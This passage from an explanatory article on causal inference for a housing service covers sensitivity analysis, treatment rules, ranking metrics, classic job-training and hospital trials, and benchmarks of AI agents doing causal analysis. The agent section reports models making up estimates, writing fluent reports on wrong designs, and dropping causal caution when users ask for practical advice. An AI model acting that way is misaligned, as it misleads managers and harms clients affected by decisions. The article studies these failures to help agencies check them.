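The same steps put the average success rate with help between 45% and 55%. The effect of case management is then between 45 − 64 = −19 and 55 − 24 = +31 percentage points. This range covers every pattern of hidden confounding up to the chosen strength, whereas Sharma and Wilder simulated only one. It would narrow only if someone measured the missing factor, as Gutman and colleagues point out.

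The range first reaches zero at Λ = 1.25, well below family support's value of 2. The model sets no limit on how strongly a hidden factor affects housing, so it allows for one that perfectly predicts who will keep a home. Such a factor could remove the gain by shifting the odds of getting help by only 25%. Family support predicts housing less well, so it would have to be more unevenly spread to do the same. No hidden factor with a value below 1.25 could remove the gain, and many with higher values would not either.

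Hidden confounding can change a recommendation even if it is too weak to bring the effect down to zero. If places are scarce and the service offers them only to groups that gain more than 5 points, a Λ of about 1.12 is enough to make it uncertain whether the severe group qualifies.

### Judging whether such a factor exists

An analyst can compare the hidden factor with recorded ones by leaving out each recorded trait in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If the housing service had not recorded difficulty, every client would appear to have odds of 1. With difficulty recorded, the odds are 4 for severe clients and 1/4 for mild ones, so difficulty has a Λ of 4. Family support could influence caseworkers much less than difficulty does and still account for the whole gain.

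VanderWeele and Mathur recommend comparisons of this kind but decline to say what counts as a large E-value, because it depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for. If the records contain several traits related to the missing one, its remaining influence is probably small. VanderWeele and Mathur think the data probably cannot answer the question if three or four important factors are missing. Some researchers use a fixed cut-off anyway. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer, treats 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal relationship. Case management's E-value of 1.8 would be well above that minimum even if case management had no effect.

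*Negative controls* can reveal hidden confounding more directly. These are treatments or outcomes for which the true effect must be zero, so any effect the analyst finds is a sign of bias. Suppose some severe clients were given a place, but their case manager resigned before the first meeting and nobody took over. Caseworkers chose these clients in the usual way, but the clients got no help. If family support explains the gain, about 50% of them will be in stable housing after a year, compared with 40% of the other unhelped clients. If the gain is real and there is no hidden confounding, the two rates should be the same. Goller and colleagues dropped internships from their German study because of a test like this.

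A negative control can miss a factor that doesn't affect it, and small samples make it less reliable still. With 100 clients in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so the service could easily overlook a 10-point bias. Tjandra and colleagues also suggest giving some clients a fake treatment in the data and checking that the method finds no effect. If the analyst assigns the fake treatment at random, this tests the method but can't detect hidden confounding, because caseworkers didn't choose who received it.

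The analyst could find out what is missing from the records by showing caseworkers two clients with near-identical files, only one of whom got a place, and asking what made the difference. Tjandra and colleagues say that health care records often lack patients' preferences and social circumstances. If several caseworkers mention relatives, caseworkers can record family support for the next few hundred clients. The service could then estimate the percentages that were invented for this example, and adjust for family support in future.

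### Rules that guard against the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, built the limit on hidden confounding into the choice of a treatment rule. Ordinary methods weight each past client by one divided by the probability of the treatment she got, which is 1.25 for a severe client with a case manager and 5 for one without. If Λ is 2, the correct weights could be anywhere from 1.125 to 1.5 and from 3 to 9. For each possible rule π, the method finds the weights that make it look worst compared with a baseline rule π₀, usually current practice. It then picks the rule with the best worst case:

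choose π to maximize min E[Y(π(X)) − Y(π₀(X))]

where Y(π(X)) is a client's outcome under the rule, and the minimum is over all hidden confounding within the limit. The baseline always scores zero against itself, so the method departs from it only for a rule that does better even in the worst case. If the limit is correct, the chosen rule will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

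Kallus and Zhou tested this on hormone therapy for women after menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy cut heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the parallel randomized trial early because heart disease had risen among the treated women. Kallus and Zhou learned rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 in the trial. They used blood pressure as the outcome and added an artificial benefit of treatment of varying size. When the benefit was moderate, ordinary rules did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious rule did better than treating nobody at some values of the limit. When the benefit was large, the cautious rule did worse than an ordinary one because it left too many women untreated.

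Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, show the drawback of caution. When any form of rule is allowed, the best cautious one treats people whose range of possible effects is entirely above zero, does not treat those whose range is entirely below it, and keeps the baseline for everyone else. They applied it to 9,223 people from an American job-training experiment, many of whom did not follow their assignment. When they ignored hidden confounding, the best rule trained almost everybody. With no training as the baseline and a Λ of 1.5 or more, the cautious rule trained almost nobody. Kallus and Zhou's original bounds were looser than necessary, which made their rule too cautious. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) tightens them, but Jin and colleagues had already used tight bounds, so this improvement would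 not have changed the job-training result.

The answer also depends on which worst case the agency wants to avoid. For severe clients at Λ = 2, the formulas in Jin and colleagues' paper give four different rules:

| Aim | Share of severe clients to help |
| :--- | :---: |
| Best worst-case gain over current practice | 80%, as now |
| Best worst-case gain over helping nobody | 0% |
| Best worst-case success rate | 100% |
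| Smallest worst-case regret | 62% |

The third rule helps everyone because the guaranteed minimum success rate is 45% with help and only 24% without it. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best choice the service could have made. The fourth rule keeps regret small by hedging, so it helps 31/(31 + 19), or 62%, of people.

Caseworkers could also go on choosing as they do now, which has a recorded success rate of 48%. Helping every severe client would change that rate by between −3 and +7 points. This range is much narrower than −19 to +31 because only a fifth of severe clients would be treated differently. Since 48% is better than a guaranteed 45%, even the third rule would then leave current practice unchanged.

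Using current practice as the baseline is safe only if that practice is reasonably good. Doctors had been prescribing hormones to prevent heart disease on the strength of observational studies. Under a cautious rule with that baseline, they would have kept prescribing hormones to any group whose range of possible effects included zero. Kallus and Zhou's rule avoided this because its baseline was to treat nobody.

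### Who chooses the limit?

The guarantee is only as reliable as the choice of Λ, which is a matter of judgment. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose it remains unresolved. They suggest making the choice less arbitrary by comparing the hidden factor with recorded traits or by using a second source of evidence, such as random assignment of eligibility.

They chose Λ using recorded traits in a study of 3,826 American children, some of whom attended Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families. Leaving out family income changed the odds by a factor of up to 3.6, and no other trait reached 2.6, so they set Λ at 3.6. An analysis that ignored hidden confounding assigned no children to Head Start. The cautious rule assigned a disadvantaged group to it and recommended no preschool for most of the others. The result was stable for Λ between 1.5 and 4.

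However, hidden factors may not resemble recorded ones. If an agency records only trivial things, leaving them out will change little, and the agency may conclude that its data are safe. Kallus and Zhou therefore also plot how each rule would perform if confounding were stronger than the analyst assumed. In the hormone data, a rule built for confounding of up to 1.05 could do harm if the true level was 1.1 to 1.2. A rule built for up to 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker.

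Other critics think the worst case is too pessimistic because it assumes that hidden bias is as strong as the limit allows for every client. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) allows a few extreme cases while limiting the rest, and Kallus and Zhou offer a version that caps the total bias. These methods give less cautious answers, but someone also has to choose the additional limits.

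The best reply to the objection is that an analyst cannot avoid choosing a value for Λ. If she skips sensitivity analysis, she has in effect set Λ to 1, the most optimistic value. She can also leave the judgment to others by reporting the value at which the advice would change. Caseworkers can say whether three-quarters of the people they help have family to fall back on, which is easier than judging whether treatment is independent of the potential outcomes.

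## Checking the estimates before anyone acts on them

An analyst can test a model that predicts who will be in stable housing by comparing its predictions for new clients with what happened to them. She cannot test estimated CATEs this way, because no client's record contains the effect of help on that client.

Accuracy at predicting outcomes is a poor check on estimated treatment effects. The decision tree that left out case management has a mean squared error of 0.2048, almost as low as the 0.2040 for a model with the exact rates with and without help. Yet the tree's estimated effect of case management is zero.

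### Comparing groups instead of individuals

The analyst can still test average effects, because she can observe one outcome in treated people and the other in untreated people. She can set aside, say, 400 of the 1,000 clients before training the model. She can then group those 400 by predicted effect and estimate each group's average effect, as Sverdrup and colleagues did with the soldiers. The model is *calibrated* if these estimates roughly match the average predictions in every group.

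Suppose the model predicts a gain of 20 points for half of the clients and zero for the rest, and the estimates from their outcomes are 10 and zero. The model's predictions separate the clients who benefit from those who don't, but they are double the estimated benefit. That error would not change who gets help first, but it would matter to a service that pays only for help worth at least 15 points, and to a client whose adviser tells her to expect a gain of 20.

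The analyst needs to check the estimates on new clients because a model's largest estimates are partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat in a new group. For the same reason, each tree in an honest causal forest uses one part of the data to choose its splits and another to estimate effects.

A good result on this check can still mislead. If the average effect is 5 points, a model that predicts a gain of 5 points for everybody matches it perfectly but is useless for choosing between clients. Errors can also cancel within a group, for instance if the model overstates the benefit for women and understates it for men, so the analyst should repeat the check for any kind of client she is worried about. The check is also unreliable in small samples. With 200 severe and 200 mild clients set aside, the estimated difference between their gains has a standard error of about 11 points. Since the true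 difference is only 10 points, a perfect model could easily seem to fail.

### Does the ranking put the right people first?

An agency with few places may care less about the size of each effect than about the order of the queue. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, offer a way to compare rankings of any origin, whether a causal forest, a risk score or a rule of thumb produced them. Their *targeting operator characteristic*, or TOC, is

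TOC(u) = average effect among the top share u of the ranking − average effect among everyone

If the housing service ranks its severe clients first, the true values are:

| Share of clients helped | Average gain among them | TOC | Extra clients housed | Extra if chosen at random |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 25% | 10 points | 5 points | 25 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 50 | 25 |
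| 75% | 6.7 points | 1.7 points | 50 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 5 points | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A *Qini curve* plots the total benefit, here the number of extra clients housed, against the number of people helped. It is easier than the TOC to explain to a manager, who can find the number of places on one axis and read the total benefit off the other.

Researchers often reduce the TOC curve to one number. A *rank-weighted average treatment effect* is a weighted average of the TOC over all shares u. Equal weights give the area under the TOC curve, or AUTOC, and weights proportional to u give the Qini coefficient. The AUTOC depends much more on the top of the ranking than the Qini coefficient does. A client 1% of the way down the list counts nearly three times as much as a client 10% of the way down in the AUTOC, but about 1.2 times as much in the Qini coefficient.

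The choice of metric can decide which ranking looks better. Using data from online advertising trials, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained two models on 320,000 people and tested them on another 320,000. One model ranked people by how much an advert would raise their chance of visiting a website, the other by their chance of visiting without it. The ranking by effect had a 25% higher AUTOC, but the Qini coefficients did not differify significantly, because the effect ranking's advantage disappeared once more than a tenth of people saw the advert. An agency does better to compare rankings at the point on the curve that matches the share of people it can afford to help.

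None of these measures shows whether the treatment works. If case management harmed everyone but harmed severe clients least, a ranking that put those clients first would still have a positive AUTOC. If case management helped everyone equally, every ranking would have an AUTOC of zero.

A score near zero can also mean that the sample is too small. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested five rankings on two large trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, with a total of about 13,600 patients. They trained models on one trial and tested them on the other, and no ranking did significantly better than chance in either. In one of the trials, the treatment had cut major heart problems and strokes by 25% on average, so doctors had good reason to offer it to such patients but no evidence for prioritizing some over others. Earlier researchers had reported that certain patients in these trials benefited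 more. After corresponding with them, Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that mistakes in method or reporting undermined some of those findings.

Even a statistically significant score should be interpreted cautiously. For the soldiers in the combat-stress study, Sverdrup and colleagues report an AUTOC of 0.063 with a standard error of 0.028 (p = 0.02). That standard error treats the trained forest as fixed, but a different random split of the soldiers would have produced a different forest and perhaps a different conclusion. If an analyst tries ten splits or ten models and reports only the best result, the test data have helped select that result and no longer provide an independent check on it.

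### Estimating what a rule would achieve

The service also wants to know how many clients would be housed if it followed a given treatment rule. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records of decisions made by a different method. The simplest approach keeps only the clients whose actual treatment matches the rule, and weights each by one divided by their probability of receiving that treatment.

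Take the rule "a case manager for every severe client and for no mild client". Among severe clients, 400 match it, of whom 200 were housed. Among mild clients, 400 match it, of whom 320 were housed. Each had an 80% chance of the treatment they got, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 clients:

(200 × 1.25 + 320 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 65%

Under the caseworkers' own choices, which used the same 500 places, 64% were housed. The rule's 1-point advantage has a standard error of about 0.7, so we can't tell from the records whether it beats the caseworkers. The same method gives an estimate of 65% housed if everyone had a case manager, at twice the cost.

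The estimate is less reliable the more a rule differs from what caseworkers did. A rule that helped only mild clients would match what caseworkers did for just 200 people, and each of them would count five times. Without overlap, there is nobody to count for some kinds of client. If an analyst picks the best of many rules, its estimated value will also tend to be too high, unless the analyst estimates it on clients who weren't used to choose the rule.

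### A biased model can pass every test

Confounding in the records affects all of these checks. In the family-support example, useless case management appeared to give severe clients a gain of 10 points. The same caseworkers handled the clients the analyst sets aside, so the false gain shows up among them too. A model that predicted this gain would appear perfectly calibrated, its TOC curve would match the table above, and its rule would appear to house 65% of clients. To find the mistake, she needs evidence from outside the records, ideally a randomized trial.

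### Job training with and without a control group

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested observational methods against a randomised trial of the National Supported Work programme, which gave people with very poor prospects up to a year of training and then help finding a job. The men were former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. The programme admitted applicants by lottery, and comparing those who got in with those who didn't showed that training raised men's later annual earnings by $886 and women's by $851. LaLonde then replaced the lottery's control group with people from national surveys, as an analyst without a trial would have to do.

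*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) summarises LaLonde's results and reanalyses the data. When LaLonde compared the trained men with men from the Current Population Survey, his regression estimates of the training's effect ranged from −$8,870 to $1,714, depending on what he adjusted for. The estimate with the most adjustments was −$805. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the right one.

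The problem was that the men in the programme overlapped little with the comparison groups. They had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 for men in that survey and $19,000 for men in another, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. A regression had to extrapolate from men with steady jobs to estimate what men without them would have earned.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They restricted the data to men whose 1974 earnings were on record, including 185 who had the training. In the trial, training raised this group's earnings by $1,794, which has become the standard benchmark. These men had been out of work longer than the full sample, which may be why they gained more. Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to find men in the survey who resembled the trained men, discarded the rest, and got an estimate close to the benchmark. Researchers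 still use the data as a test, and Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) have tried AI agents on it in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*.

Imbens and Xu ran a range of modern methods on this smaller group, before and after *trimming*, which removes people who have no close counterparts on the other side:

| | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
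| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Benchmark from the trial | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Raw difference from the survey men | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Modern methods before trimming | All positive, several near the benchmark | $4 to $2,420 |
| Benchmark after trimming | $1,911 | $306 |
| Modern methods after trimming | Close to the benchmark | All negative |
| "Effect" on 1975 earnings, before the training | Large and negative | Large and negative |

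Trimming made the methods agree with each other. It reduces precision less than one might expect, because the small number of trained men already limits it. But trimming also changes which men the estimates describe. In the second survey's column, the benchmark itself fell from $1,794 to $306 because the men who remained were a different group. Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that they are accurate. The estimates in that column were negative, though they are too imprecise to rule out $306.

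The last row is a *placebo test*, here a negative control that uses earnings from before the training. Even after trimming, every method found a large negative effect, though the true effect is zero. The test is somewhat harder to pass than the real analysis, which can adjust for 1975 earnings. Still, it suggests that the trained men differed from the survey men in ways the other recorded traits did not capture. Imbens and Xu think the good results with the first survey may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". In LaLonde's original sample of men, modern methods still do not reproduce the benchmark.

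Estimates of who gained most were less accurate than estimates of the average. With the first survey as the comparison, one method's average effect was close to the benchmark, but its CATEs for the trained men ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative. Estimates for the same men from the trial ranged from −$236 to $3,817. Trimming made the two sets roughly agree in this sample, but the CATEs still did not match in LaLonde's original sample of men or in the sample of women. The trial's own CATEs come from fewer than 500 men and are noisy, so a perfect match is unlikely. Even so, if an agency's estimated average effect agrees with a published trial, that is little evidence that its advice to particular people is right.

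### People who would have improved anyway

Many programmes have no comparison group, and their staff judge them by comparing clients before and after. This is especially misleading when the programme picks people at their worst. Suppose everyone in a town of 1,000 has a 20% chance of a crisis in any six months. About 200 have one, and a service enrols them. In the next six months only about 40 of the 200 will have another, so crises fall by 80% even if the service does nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

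The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in a very poor city in New Jersey, ran a well-known programme for people who were often in hospital. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients after discharge, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Other cities used federal money to copy the programme when the evidence for it was a before-and-after study of 36 patients and a matched comparison at four other sites.

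*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care between 2014 and 2017. The patients had at least two chronic conditions and further difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or a lack of social support. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. After adjustment, the programme group's readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.0 to 7.6.

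A before-and-after study of the same patients would have made the programme look very effective. The share of the programme group with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But patients could join only if they had been admitted in those earlier six months, so the share began at 100% and could only fall. It fell just as far in the control group. When the researchers used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the share appeared to rise by 29 points.

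The programme may still have helped, because the trial could have missed a reduction of less than 6 points and was too small to study particular kinds of patient. The programme aimed to give each patient a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, but only 28% got both. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who took part more, and argue that the main analysis missed a real effect. However, the trial randomised only the offer of the programme, not how fully each patient took part. Patients with a phone and a stable address may find it easier both to keep appointments and to stay well, so this comparison reintroduces confounding.

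The same pattern appeared in a trial of food as medicine. In *Effect of an intensive food-as-medicine program on health and health care use*, Doyle, Alsan and colleagues studied 500 people who had type 2 diabetes, trouble affording food, and an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects blood sugar over the previous few months) of at least 8%. Half could start the programme at once, and half had to wait six months. It supplied groceries for ten meals a week for the whole household, along with dietitians, nurses and health coaching, and cost about $2,000 a person.

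After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 1.5 points in the programme group and 1.3 points in the waiting group, according to a news story reposted in Awesome Capital's *Food as Diabetes Medicine?* (2023). The adjusted difference favoured the programme by 0.10 points, with a confidence interval from 0.46 points in its favour to 0.25 points against it. People in the programme saw dietitians more often and were more likely to say that their diet had improved. MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative's *Food as Medicine* reports that the waiting group's HbA1c did not fall any further when that group joined the programme.

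Regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall in both groups, since people needed a high reading to join. Ordinary treatment may also explain some of it, because many people in the waiting group had prescriptions for diabetes drugs. Comparing the two groups accounts for both effects without separating them. One weakness is that only 349 of the 500 people had a blood test at six months.

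Other food programmes have had different results. HealthDay describes a trial of medically tailored groceries in which HbA1c fell by 0.66 points with the programme and 0.25 without it. That programme seems to have worked, though a before-and-after study would have estimated its effect at 0.66 points instead of 0.41. In a trial of subsidies for fresh produce, Drake and Buckman found that HbA1c was 0.20 points worse than under usual care.

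### What a reviewer should demand

Someone who has to approve a model for the housing service should ask for the following before any caseworker sees an estimate:

1. Results on clients whom the developers set aside before training. Clients from a later year or another office are better still, because the model will have to work on people like that.
2. Predicted and estimated effects side by side for each group, with the number of helped and unhelped clients in each and the margins of error.
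3. The benefit of the ranking at the number of places the service really has, next to that of a simpler ranking such as baseline risk or a questionnaire score.
4. The estimated value of the proposed rule compared with what caseworkers do now, and how many past clients the estimate rests on.
5. A placebo test on housing *before* the decision. Several years of housing history make this far more informative. Imbens and Xu give the example of a study of lottery players that passed such a test easily, with six years of earlier earnings on record.
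6. A list of the clients whom trimming removed, since the evidence does not cover them.

If the only evidence is that clients improved after they got help, the reviewer should reject the model. A team that cannot have a permanent control group can delay help for some clients and track how they change while they wait. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial for people who use a lot of care, does this with waiting periods of two to eight months.

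When a decision could make someone lose her home, the reviewer should also ask for a randomized trial, either of the same kind of help elsewhere or of the service's own programme during its rollout. The service would need about 770 severe clients, close to the size of the Camden trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in stable housing from 40% to 50%. It would need about 2,500 clients to confirm that severe clients gain more than mild ones. A single service may never reach that number, but several towns that offer the same kind of case management could run the trial together.

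## Handing the analysis to an AI agent

A housing service with no statistician can now give its client records to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code, and ask whether case management works. For the 1,000 clients in the running example, an agent that compares everyone with a case manager to everyone without one would report that case management lowers the chance of stable housing by 16 percentage points. An agent that adjusts for difficulty would report an average gain of 5 points. An agent that looks only at severe clients and adjusts for their rent arrears at six months would report no effect. Each analysis would run without error and come with a fluent report, so a manager who reads one may have no way to tell whether it is right.

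A statistician would probably have started by asking how staff chose which clients to help. That information is not in the file, and an agent may never ask for it.

### Which steps software can check

| Step | What software can check | What someone must know about the service |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Define the treatment, the alternative and the start date | Whether the columns exist and the dates are in order | What clients without a case manager got instead |
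| Choose a design | Little, beyond whether the data have the right form | Whether staff judgment, a lottery or the duty rota decided who got a place |
| Choose what to adjust for | Whether staff recorded a trait after help began | What caseworkers considered but never wrote down |
| Compare the groups | Overlap, and whether the groups match after weighting | Whether the clients left after trimming are the ones the service wants to advise |
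| Estimate the effect | Whether the code runs and gives the same answer twice | Very little |
| Test for hidden confounding | How strong a hidden factor would have to be | Whether such a factor exists |
| Write the report | Whether its numbers match the output | Whether its conclusion fits these clients and this kind of help |

In Netflix's open-source oci-agent, as Chou and colleagues describe it, a human "principal" writes the analysis plan and judges the result. An AI agent called the actor runs the analysis in a prepared notebook that uses standard statistical libraries. A second agent, the critic, reviews the checks and lists weaknesses. Netflix has run more than 100 analyses a month this way since June 2026.

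In one case, Netflix wanted to know whether a new kind of entertainment kept people subscribed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the plan alone, ran a defensible regression and wrote a polished report. Inside the workflow, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. Most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment, and those who tried it may already have been keener on Netflix. The critic flagged the poor overlap, and the workflow trimmed the data. Nobody knows the true effect, and some of the gap between the estimates could come from a real difference in the effect on all subscribers and on those left after trimming.

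### Tests with a known answer

Chou and colleagues also ran the workflow on 231 simulated datasets with known true effects, taken from a 2016 competition. Its 95% confidence intervals for the effect on treated people contained the true effect about 95% of the time. For the harder task of estimating the effect on everyone, the critic graded 192 estimates satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory, and the satisfactory ones were clearly more accurate. These results are good evidence that an agent can spot weak overlap, but they don't show whether it can spot hidden confounding, because the competition's organizers had included every confounder in the data.

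On ten of these datasets, the researchers varied how much support Claude Sonnet 4.6 received. It recovered the true effect in nine cases out of ten when it had the full workflow. When it had only the plan, a small sample of the data and a file path, it made up estimates unrelated to the true effects. Letting it write its own code gave results in between.

The researchers then used the LaLonde job-training data, but a model might have memorized the published estimate of $1,794. To prevent this, they resampled the records, renamed the columns and shifted the trained men's earnings so that the true effect changed. The model's estimates changed with the true effect, so it was not repeating the published figure. With the full workflow, the median error was 19% with one survey as the comparison group and 52% with the other, or roughly $340 and $930 on an effect of $1,794. Without the workflow,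 the model could not reliably keep its error below 100%, even when it wrote and ran its own code.

The critic refused to approve the estimate in 19 of the 20 attempts with the harder survey, where overlap was very poor. An agency would want this behaviour. But Imbens and Xu found that both surveys fail a placebo test even after trimming, so good overlap would not have been enough to justify approval.

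### Choosing the wrong design and getting a plausible number

In the Netflix tests a person had already written the plan, whereas *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested whether a model could write one. It has 174 questions from 73 published papers and three textbooks, and it scores the design separately from the estimate. GPT-5.3 named the right general strategy for 81% of the questions, but got every part of the design right for only 38%. Its estimates looked much better, with a median error of 13.5% and 83% falling within the reference confidence interval. An agency that saw only the estimates would have had little warning that most of the designs contained a mistake.

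Some of those mistakes were harmless, such as giving the effect a different technical name, which the model did in 28 of the 44 questions about cut-off rules. Others would matter to a housing service. In 42 cases the model left out traits it needed to adjust for, and in 10 it adjusted for something it shouldn't have, such as a consequence of the treatment.

Forty of the questions relied on unconfoundedness, as an analysis of agency records usually does. The model chose the right strategy for only 16. For the other 24, it treated the data as coming from a randomized trial and adjusted for nothing. All 24 concerned one study of home visits to infants, so they don't show how often a model would make this mistake with other data. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the mistake. A housing agency's file could easily have a column called "assigned to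 case management".

Older models had similar trouble. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's o3 on more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. For choice of method, GPT-5-mini scored on average 54 out of 100 on published studies and 82 on the textbook and simulated questions. The OpenAI models picked the right outcome more than 90% of the time but the right controls only about half the time. Models also often defaulted to ordinary regression.

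An AI agent's code can run without an error and still not give a reliable estimate. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) examined 426 analyses by seven models that had finished without an error. In 15.5% of them, the program either gave no usable estimate or gave one that was more than 50% off the reference value. With a 10% margin, the share rose to 27%.

In a second test, nine models each had to commit to a design before seeing any data, and then carry it out. They matched the reference estimate and its standard error in 15% of attempts. When the researchers gave the models the correct design instead, with detailed instructions for carrying it out, the success rate rose to 51.5%. Many of the remaining failures were programs that did not run, since the models worked under tight limits and could not retry. The improvement was less convincing on newer test cases. On the last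 two, only the Claude models gained, and Claude agents had built the reference designs.

### Do newer models know when to decline?

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested twelve agents with questions about invented datasets. Some questions could not be answered from the data, and the only correct response to those was to decline. On a 100-task exam, GPT-6 Astra declined almost exactly when it should have. Several other models correctly answered nearly every answerable question but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

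Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a single right answer, including whether to decline, compared with 73% for GLM 5.3 and 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. The provider's safety filter blocked some of Fable's answers. On a harder exam, from which the researchers had removed scenarios that triggered the filter, Fable passed 85% and Astra passed 90%.

These results are much better than GPT-5.3's on published studies, but unlike that test, *CausalDS* provided a story with each dataset that described what caused what, including causes nobody had measured. One story described soil permeability as an unobserved cause of both whether farmers irrigated and how much soil they lost. A model could conclude from careful reading that the effect of irrigation on soil loss couldn't be estimated from the data. The housing service's file doesn't mention that clients with helpful relatives are more likely to get a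 case manager, so someone who knows this has to tell the agent.

The models were also overconfident about answerable questions. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the true effect but was too narrow to include it.

### When the agent collects the evidence

An agency might instead ask an agent to plan a pilot. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes ACED-Bench, in which an agent has 15 experiments to find out why a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, is failing. The agent must recommend a change that works and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. The agents had more trouble deciding what to test than interpreting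 the results. When the researchers specified exactly which effect to look for, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of questions correctly with their best setup.

In some of these systems, a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, so each needed a different policy. No model solved more than 6% of these systems. They were especially hard because they also had a second fault to repair, but they most closely match the housing service's problem of deciding whom to help. Across all the systems, a short script that ranked the possible changes by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix about as often as the best agent (51% against 53%). An agency may therefore not need an agent for this part of the work.

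*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents hold other factors fixed while they test one. In 3,802 simulated investigations, agents running on 13 models bought observations and experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome. On one shared set of 15 tasks, two of six models ran about ten controlled experiments per task, while the other four ran at most one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks when the researchers supplied controlled evidence, and in nine when the experiments let other factors vary. Across the whole benchmark, 94.5% of errors arose before the final step, drawing a conclusion.

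Three models ran no controlled experiments until they received a written five-step procedure. With it, they ran about three to five per task and found the exact set of causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 100% of tasks without the procedure.

How much this skill matters to a housing service depends on the question. To learn whether case management works, the service could assign places by lottery and would not have to hold anything else fixed. It would need to hold other things fixed to learn which part of case management matters, such as the help with benefits or the calls to landlords.

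### Caution that disappears when someone wants advice

An agent that can detect when data cannot support a causal claim may still make one. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal judgment in 92–100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7–18% when prompted for practical advice about the same data. When the user wanted a concrete recommendation or reasons to support one, only 1 of 200 responses stayed cautious.

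A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71–100% of cases, so the models could identify the problem, at least in these six scenarios. But a manager who doesn't know the reasoning needs checking is unlikely to send that request. Okumura suggests having one agent propose an action and another check the causal reasoning.

### Wider access or confident mistakes?

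Supporters argue that these agents bring competent analysis to organizations that could not otherwise afford it. *Causal AI Scientist*, for example, describes an agent that chooses a method from a decision tree and tests that method's assumptions before estimating anything. Supporters can fairly add that a small charity's alternative is often a before-and-after comparison, which can make a useless programme look effective. Software can also check overlap repeatedly without fatigue.

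The Netflix results support this argument as it applies to the calculations, provided that the agent uses fixed, tested code. They do not show that the model itself is consistent, or that an agency can manage without an expert. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the same ACED-Bench cases was 43%, 22% and 31% in three separate runs. At Netflix, people such as data scientists write the plan and can judge the critic's report. A charity with no statistician has nobody to do this.

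Critics worry that agents will produce confident estimates from data that cannot support them. GPT-5.3's design errors and Okumura's experiment both justify this concern. GPT-6 Astra's record of declining to give such estimates suggests that the problem is shrinking when someone has described the situation fully. But improving the model cannot supply missing facts about how staff chose clients, so the concern remains strongest for ordinary agency records.

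### Approving the assumptions first

A manager who has already seen a gain of 10 points will find the assumptions behind it easier to believe. The agency should therefore settle them before anyone sees an estimate, much as Zhang and colleagues made each model commit to a design before it saw the data:

1. The agent reads the column names and a description of the service, but no outcomes. It drafts one page that sets out the treatment, the alternative, the start date, the outcome, the traits to adjust for and how staff chose clients.
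2. A caseworker who helped make those choices corrects the page. The agent asks her what she knew about clients that isn't in the file, and which of the listed traits case management could have changed.
3. The agent runs the checks that don't need the final outcome. These include overlap, the number of clients left after trimming, and a placebo test on housing before the decision.
4. A named person approves the page or stops the analysis. The agency keeps a dated copy that nobody can alter unnoticed.
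5. Fixed code produces the estimate, its margin of error and the strength of hidden confounding that would change the advice.
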